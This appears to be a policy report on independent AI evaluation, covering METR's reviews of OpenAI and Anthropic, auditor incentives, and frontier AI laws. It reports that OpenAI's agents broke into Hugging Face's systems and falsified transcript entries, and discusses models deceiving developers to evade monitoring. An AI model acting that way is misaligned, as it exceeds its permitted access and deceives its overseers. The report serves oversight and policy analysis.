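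The public and private versions of the risk report described the acceleration differently. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, a claim that Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported to investors. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

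The phrase "not yet twice as fast" is accurate for an estimate of 1.97, but readers can't tell from it how close the estimate was to 2. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," something an outsider with only the public version could not have known.

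### The terms compared

| | OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident | Anthropic and the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research | About two and a half full-time staff from METR |
| Time | Six days on site over three visits, 29 July to 16 August | Eleven weeks, 12 August to 29 October |
| Questions | Seven, about one incident within set dates | Whether progress had sped up and how much AI contributed, plus a review of part of a risk report |
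| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, talks with nine researchers | Internal data, about 15 interviews, a private risk report |
| Use of the models studied | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | None of the unreleased models, and METR did not ask for any |
| Access to company systems | No direct access to relevant data; the team requested datasets | Not unrestricted; Anthropic could decline requests |
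| Payment | No fee; about $400,000 in free model use | No fee; free model use, mostly for data analysis |
| Redaction right | Any non-public information | Any non-public information |
| Main redactions | Most raw reasoning passages and some details of the main model | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What METR could disclose about the terms | The scope and terms in outline, and where important redactions occurred | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |

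The companies' redaction rights appear almost identical, but they used them very differently. OpenAI withheld wording and technical detail but left most of the account intact. The evidence at Anthropic was about how the company builds its models, which a competitor would want to know. Similar redaction rights can therefore lead to a well-documented report on one subject and a report with mostly conclusions on another.

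### Whether such terms allow independence

In September, before either November report, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

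The OpenAI investigation supports the complaints about staffing and authority. Three people could read only a small fraction of the transcripts, and they depended on OpenAI's goodwill for every additional dataset, the computing power to analyse it and the chance to return. METR confirms in a footnote that the prospect of losing access affects its decisions even when nobody threatens it.

The evidence on social ties is more mixed. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey about model use. Friendships evidently didn't prevent that criticism or the one in November. They may still have softened others, but outsiders can't tell because they can't compare the published reports with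 the drafts.

METR defends the OpenAI investigation on the grounds that the company was forthcoming, shared more data when asked, and set a strong precedent for bringing in outsiders early. When Anthropic announced the embedded METR team in October, it said that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they assess. Anthropic cannot veto that team's conclusions but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This makes the team's right to publish its conclusions less valuable, because Anthropic can remove the evidence for them.

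Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling up AI safely, replied on X to the November assessment. Brinsa reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made its work harder to check. He defended the redactions on the same grounds as the company had. METR did not endorse this reasoning and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep it from a second evaluator, who could read the same material under the same confidentiality terms and publish a view on whether METR had interpreted it reasonably.

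## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose METR for its 2026 review and could remove material from the published report, but neither paid METR a fee. Choosing the auditor, paying it and editing its report can each bias an audit, even if the auditor never lies.

Suppose five competent evaluators test the same model, and their estimates of how often it gives dangerous answers are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. A developer that knows which evaluator tends to produce low figures can hire that one and publish 1%, although the average is 3%. The other four may guess why they lost the work and become more lenient.

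Once hired, an auditor has a financial reason to be lenient. If a contract is worth $2 million a year and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it from 10% to 40%, the harsh report costs the auditor an expected $600,000 a year. The auditor can be lenient without inventing results, for example by stopping its tests a little early or counting an ambiguous answer as a pass.

A developer's edits can make a sound audit misleading. In the methotrexate example, an auditor might write that the model gave a weekly dose as a daily one in three of 400 answers. If the developer removes the figures as confidential test details, readers learn only that the auditor found some dosing errors. That is true, but a doctor can't judge from it how serious the problem is.

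### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

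The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules and moved the other 233, chosen at random, to new ones. For this second group, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

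Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors picked a passing number without measuring anything. About 29% of their particulate reports falsely showed a plant within the limit, and the new rules cut such false reports by about 80%.

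Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

Many auditing firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year. They reported far more truthfully on plants that researchers had assigned to them than on plants that had hired them, so their incentives mattered more than their honesty or skill. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

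### How far the result applies to AI

An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has the same incentive as a Gujarat auditor, but the effect may be very different in size. Gujarat's auditors worked in a market where false readings were routine and fees often didn't cover honest work. Many AI evaluators entered the field because they worry about the technology, and they would lose their reputation if someone exposed a false report. An 80% cut in false findings is therefore too much to expect from the same reforms.

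AI audits are also harder to re-check than chimney emissions. An engineer can measure the same chimney a week later and compare the reading with a legal limit. Someone could also rerun 400 medication questions if the developer keeps the same version of the model, but there is no legal limit on how deceptive a model may be. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up depended heavily on its assumptions, so a second team could reach a different figure without either team being dishonest.

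Random assignment worked in Gujarat, where there were hundreds of plants and many auditors. It would help less with only three or four AI evaluators, because each would expect to meet the same few developers again. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, so an accurate report could lead to a penalty. Most AI audits aren't backed by that kind of authority. The trial also didn't test limits on editing rights, so the argument for them relies on reasoning and on what has happened in AI.

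### Anthropic's money and METR's donors

The table applies the three tests to recent arrangements at the two companies.

| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator | Who pays | Who can edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | No fee from OpenAI, but free use of its models | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic can't veto conclusions but can require some redactions |
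| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, if it treats Accenture like other new evaluators |

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads Accenture's work at Anthropic, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards. Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. When it announced the partnership, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It said it would pay directly for now, although pooled or government funding would be better.

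Payment is only part of the problem. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. As a customer, Accenture isn't strictly a third party. A large customer has a reason to find faults that could hurt its own business, but less reason to publish them, since its clients might then ask why it relies on the product.

In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. Accenture as a whole probably passes the financial part of that test. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of the consultancy's revenue. But a small share of revenue is weak protection, because the people who run an audit may depend on one client much more than their firm does. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in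 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen still approved accounts that hid large debts.

METR avoids this problem by taking no money from AI companies. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office, and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, according to its funding update, so refusing fees hasn't kept it small. But it accepts a lot of free model use from developers, who could withdraw it.

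Donors also influence evaluators, mainly by choosing which subjects to fund. METR studies whether people could lose control of advanced AI, and its donors presumably support it for that reason. An evaluator funded this way may never test whether a chatbot gets drug doses wrong. Apollo Research, which also evaluates frontier models, takes the opposite position on fees in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It argues that evaluators should receive fair pay and wants the field to resemble larger, established industries. Fees could support many more evaluators than donations can, which is a good argument for having someone other than the audited company distribute them.

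### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over publication in private talks, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

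Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. Newer evaluators need Anthropic's approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting to sign off on entire reports. It removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

Anthropic's answer confirms that it has a right of approval over what new evaluators publish. A new evaluator may well misunderstand a model, but Anthropic doesn't need that right to correct mistakes. It could comment on a draft, and publish a rebuttal if the evaluator refused to change it. The right also applies when an evaluator is most eager to please, since a newcomer presumably has to win Anthropic's trust before it can publish freely.

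The companies told evaluators that embedded staff could carry secrets to rivals. The worry is reasonable, and outsiders' computers are also a risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. According to Reuters, the talks covered having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. An observer might protect secrets, but an engineer is less likely to mention a skipped test with a colleague listening. If the ban covered whole organisations, METR would have to leave either OpenAI or Anthropic.

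Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that, to judge risk, an evaluator may need information the company considers vital intellectual property. No contract can change that. For example, if a new training method makes a model both more capable and harder to monitor, the company has a commercial reason to hide the detail the public most needs.

An evaluator may also edit its own report before the company sees a draft. Companies had to approve some of METR's earlier reports before publication, but none of the four developers in its early 2026 pilot study could veto the public report. METR still objected to redactions only when the stakes seemed fairly high, and it avoided inviting comparisons of the companies' safety. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. Omitting such claims is ordinary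 caution, but avoiding comparisons is a greater loss because customers and regulators often need to know which developer is more careful.

### Personal ties and a small field

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That is a fair answer about the August report, but the marriage would be a conflict of interest in any later METR work on OpenAI unless the investigator stayed out of it. Curi also mentions an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR.

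AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Anthropic also wrote to the US government some years ago that red-teaming talent was inside private AI companies. This is a good reason to let former employees work as evaluators, but it doesn't justify giving an evaluator a case that involves her shares or a close relative. Even if the field had only 50 qualified people, it could keep two or three off a case.

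Auditors from outside this circle have their own problems. Defence contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems, but they do so for clients. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would have the expertise and no wish to flatter, but they would also have strong incentives to exaggerate faults and copy what they saw.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

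Evaluators also depend on employees willing to speak to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reported that OpenAI and the researchers give different reasons for the firings.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about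 the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts may overlap more than they seem to. OpenAI could have objected to a particular disclosure, or to how someone made it, without objecting to contact with METR in general. An employee whose work includes talking to an evaluator could also break a rule that the company had never made clear. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies.

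Even if OpenAI was right, its remaining staff may now check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question. Whistleblower laws may not protect them, since many cover reports to the authorities but not messages to a private nonprofit. A developer that wants frank interviews could state in writing which subjects employees may discuss with which evaluators, and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

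### The government's own testers

A government testing centre doesn't need a developer's fees, but it answers to politicians. The American centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. According to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that PBS News carried in November, CAISSI officials were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

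Such reporting could be harmless coordination, but an administration may want a mild finding about a company it favours or a harsh one about a critic, and informal instructions leave few records. Curi reports that the White House prefers to let the industry find ways to police itself, so it might also want the centre to do less. Publishing the centre's test methods and results on a fixed schedule would make interference easier to notice.

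NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* recommends that the federal government give independent auditors more support and be able to run evaluations itself if private ones fall short. Government evaluators under political pressure might fail in the same cases as the private auditors they are supposed to correct.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Pooled funding.** Developers could pay a levy into a common fund that would pay the evaluators. If four developers each paid $50 million a year, the fund would have $200 million a year, about as much as Anthropic expects to invest annually in its partnership with Accenture. No single company could punish a harsh report by cancelling a contract. The levy would have to be compulsory, though, or a company could leave after a bad result. Whoever ran the fund would also decide which risks evaluators studied.

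Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that money alone is not enough. It also calls for profession-wide rules, rotation of assessors who work with a single company, and a protected channel for them to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Rotation slows assessments, since each new team has to learn how the company works.

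If a public body assigned evaluators, developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. There are so few evaluators that the body might have little choice. If two of six qualified groups had conflicts of interest and one was busy, three would remain. Those three might still hesitate to offend a developer whose voluntary cooperation they needed for other research. The body would also need protection from the kind of political pressure people worry about with CAISI.

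Accreditation can screen out people who don't know how to test a model. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, stresses evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. An accrediting body could examine both. But Gujarat's regulator had approved the auditors who filed false readings there, so accreditation does little about incentives. Expensive paperwork could also drive out small nonprofits and leave the work to large consultancies that have more business ties with developers.

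**An overseer of auditors.** After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. It sets standards for firms that audit public companies, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or ban them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the law gives that job to a committee of independent directors and bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The rules also forbid most joint business ventures between an auditor and its client, but let the auditor buy the client's products as an ordinary customer. By that standard, Accenture's use of Claude Code might be acceptable, but its partnership with Anthropic would need much closer examination.

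The board's record is mixed. It found that in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the board deliberately inspects many risky ones. Still, two decades of oversight haven't made auditors reliable. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had used stolen information about which audits the board planned to inspect. Some of it came from former board employees whom KPMG had hired.

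An AI overseer would have to recruit from the same small field as evaluators and developers, so it would be at least as exposed to this problem. It would also have few agreed standards to enforce. But it could do roughly what the engineers did in Gujarat. There would be perhaps a dozen frontier audits a year, so its staff could repeat part of the testing in every one.

The easiest remedy is to give auditors a right to disclose redactions, which developers can do without a new law. METR was able to disclose that both OpenAI and Anthropic had made redactions in its 2026 reviews. It has sometimes also assessed the redactions themselves. For a review published in March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, then assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the company's stated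 reasons for them.

The right has limits even when a company respects it. METR found some of Anthropic's later redactions hard to describe without revealing what the company wanted to hide. Readers who learn that evidence is missing also have reason to be less confident in a conclusion, but they can't tell from the disclosure whether that evidence would have made them more or less worried.

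## Laws that require disclosure, audits or incident reports

OpenAI and Anthropic each admitted outside evaluators voluntarily in 2026. Laws can take part of that choice away from developers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and New York City has an older law on hiring software. Most of these laws rely on the company's own account of its risks, but Illinois and New York City also require an outside audit.

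### What American states require of frontier developers

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first American law on frontier AI safety. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 50,000 chips would take about two months to perform that many. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

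A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

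With each new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. Every three months, developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models their own staff use. The public can't obtain those summaries. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction where they safely can, and they must keep the full version for five years.

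The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A developer that expected to earn $50 million from an early release would risk a fine of at most 2% of that amount for a single violation.

A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to write a vague one. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the framework required extra safeguards only if a model combined high hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". SB 53 does not give an outside auditor the job of deciding whether OpenAI complied.

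New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's definitions and duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

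Illinois went furthest. Its law takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the company's premises. It may pay the auditor but can't tie the fee to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The rule on financial interests could be a problem if Anthropic wanted to use Accenture as its auditor, because the two are partners in a large joint investment.

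The audit report must disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, along with any material failure to comply. The company must publish a redacted copy with a summary within 30 days. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audit checks whether a company followed the law and its own framework. A developer could therefore pass by carefully following a weak framework, and the auditor does not have to test any models.

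The table compares the state laws with the EU's AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Model duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Main targets | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | General-purpose models, with extra duties usually above 10^25 operations |
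| What they produce | Framework, model reports, internal-use summaries | Same | Same, plus an annual audit | Technical documents, training-data summary, risk assessments |
| Who sees it | Public sees the first two; the state sees the summaries | Same | Same; public also sees a redacted audit | Mainly the EU's AI Office; public sees the training-data summary |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
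| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Compulsory outside check | No | No | Yes | Not in the Act; usually under the Code |

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

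The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
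- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three categories. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but the law makes loss of control reportable only if somebody is hurt. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators narrowed some categories to actual harm before passing the bill.

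The fourth category is harder to dismiss. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine each of its conditions. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, METR found that agents had falsified transcript entries, which is some evidence that they had. The break-in happened during a test, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception, so this condition is arguably met too.

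The last condition is the main obstacle. Arnold and Llerena argue that greater hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but that most improvements in AI do too, and that this incident fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. The opposing argument is that about 700 agents joined an unsupervised attack on a real company, and the law lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one way a catastrophe can occur. Snow's reading is defensible, but he gave it before METR published its findings, and a court could reasonably disagree.

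Even a mandatory report would have needed to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. California exempts such reports from its public records law, so the public would have learned much less from one than from OpenAI's own announcement.

The larger problem is that a developer has to know whether an incident demonstrates increased catastrophic risk before it knows whether to report it. Often only an investigation could settle that, but the report is supposed to help the state decide whether to investigate. Arnold and Llerena would make loss of control and model theft reportable even when nobody is hurt, and would let regulators adjust the categories and demand more detail. They suggest that developers send a short notice first and a full account after containing the problem.

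A lower threshold would bring in more reports that turn out not to matter. The emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, but a rule limited to models that break into other organisations' systems would not overwhelm the office with reports. OpenAI itself, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

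Voluntary disclosure was also incomplete. Mission Local notes that Reuters later linked OpenAI to an earlier, undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. California's attorney general eventually used other powers. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that he opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena. In November he sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the break-in, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

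### The European rules and their code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before that date. Providers must document how they built each model, give companies that build it into their own AI systems the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

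The Commission has been able to fine these companies since August 2026. For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, which is far harder to absorb than California's $1 million. The AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through its software interface or source code. No American state has given its regulator comparable powers to inspect a frontier model.

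The Act lets developers do their own testing. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further, but signing it is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

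Signatories to the Code promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the second exception could apply often. Another weakness is that the developer chooses the evaluator.

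After release, signatories give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to sue evaluators who test in good faith and follow set rules, and not to delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. These terms resemble the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but they cover only evaluators the company admits.

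The Code's incident rules would probably have covered more of the Hugging Face break-in than SB 53 did. Signatories report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is injured. However, the Act governs models on the EU market, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it had to report only on the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

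### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, under Local Law 144. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. Fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 for each later violation, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

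For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, which means an applicant had about a one in 20 chance of finding an audit report on a given employer's website.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, that means the software's score must outweigh any other factor or overrule the human. Suppose software ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 100. The employer can say that the recruiter makes the decision, although she never sees the other 1,900. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to explain why they posted nothing. Wright and colleagues therefore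 couldn't tell a violation from a lawful omission, a situation they call "null compliance".

The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, which isn't surprising, since few applicants know what software rejected them. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

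The frontier laws are less exposed to the coverage loophole, because revenue and computing power are easier to establish than how heavily a recruiter relied on a score. But SB 53's incident rule has a similar weakness, because the developer initially decides whether an event demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. If it files no report, the state can't tell whether there was anything to report. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

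### Protection for staff who report problems

Company staff are often the only people who could expose an incident that a developer wrongly kept quiet. As a California Assembly analysis notes, current and former OpenAI employees complained in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks.

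SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's disclosure rules. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her own manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

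SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre engineer who notices agents exchanging messages they shouldn't be able to send probably isn't covered, and neither is a contractor. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report lawbreaking, but a serious danger may not break any law. The engineer who logged the methotrexate errors would also gain little from SB 53, because a fault that injures patients one at a time doesn't count as a catastrophic risk.

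The list of people she can tell is also short, and it excludes journalists and outside evaluators. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October may well have been covered employees, but the law gives them no clear protection for messages to METR.

Illinois uses the same narrow definition of a covered employee. New York removed whistleblower protections from its final text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so staff there depend on the state's general employment law. The EU offers the broadest protection. Since August 2026 its whistleblower rules have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. In some circumstances the rules also cover people who go public. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. American staff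 otherwise rely on older laws written for particular subjects, such as securities fraud.

### Voluntary promises in Washington

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The FRONTIER Act reached the House of Representatives in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, but it imposes no duties unless enacted. Goyal and colleagues note that proposed federal legislation has included audit requirements for frontier developers.

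The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. A presidential order in June led to a framework for government review of some powerful models before release. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials finished the framework on 1 August and showed it to selected companies. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. In September, more than 25 groups from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favours the largest companies.

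The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy is justified, since a list of the attacks the government tests for would help developers prepare for the tests and help attackers avoid them. But the government could publish which models it reviews and what happens after a bad result without revealing its test questions. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the reviews are demanding or just a formality.

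The Accord on Super Intelligence, with its loose promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators, also depends on goodwill. A company that breaks such a promise may be embarrassed, but it doesn't face the penalties it would under SB 53.

At the same time, the administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to limit state laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, as IAPP describes. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Congress would have to pass a law overriding it or a court would have to strike it down.

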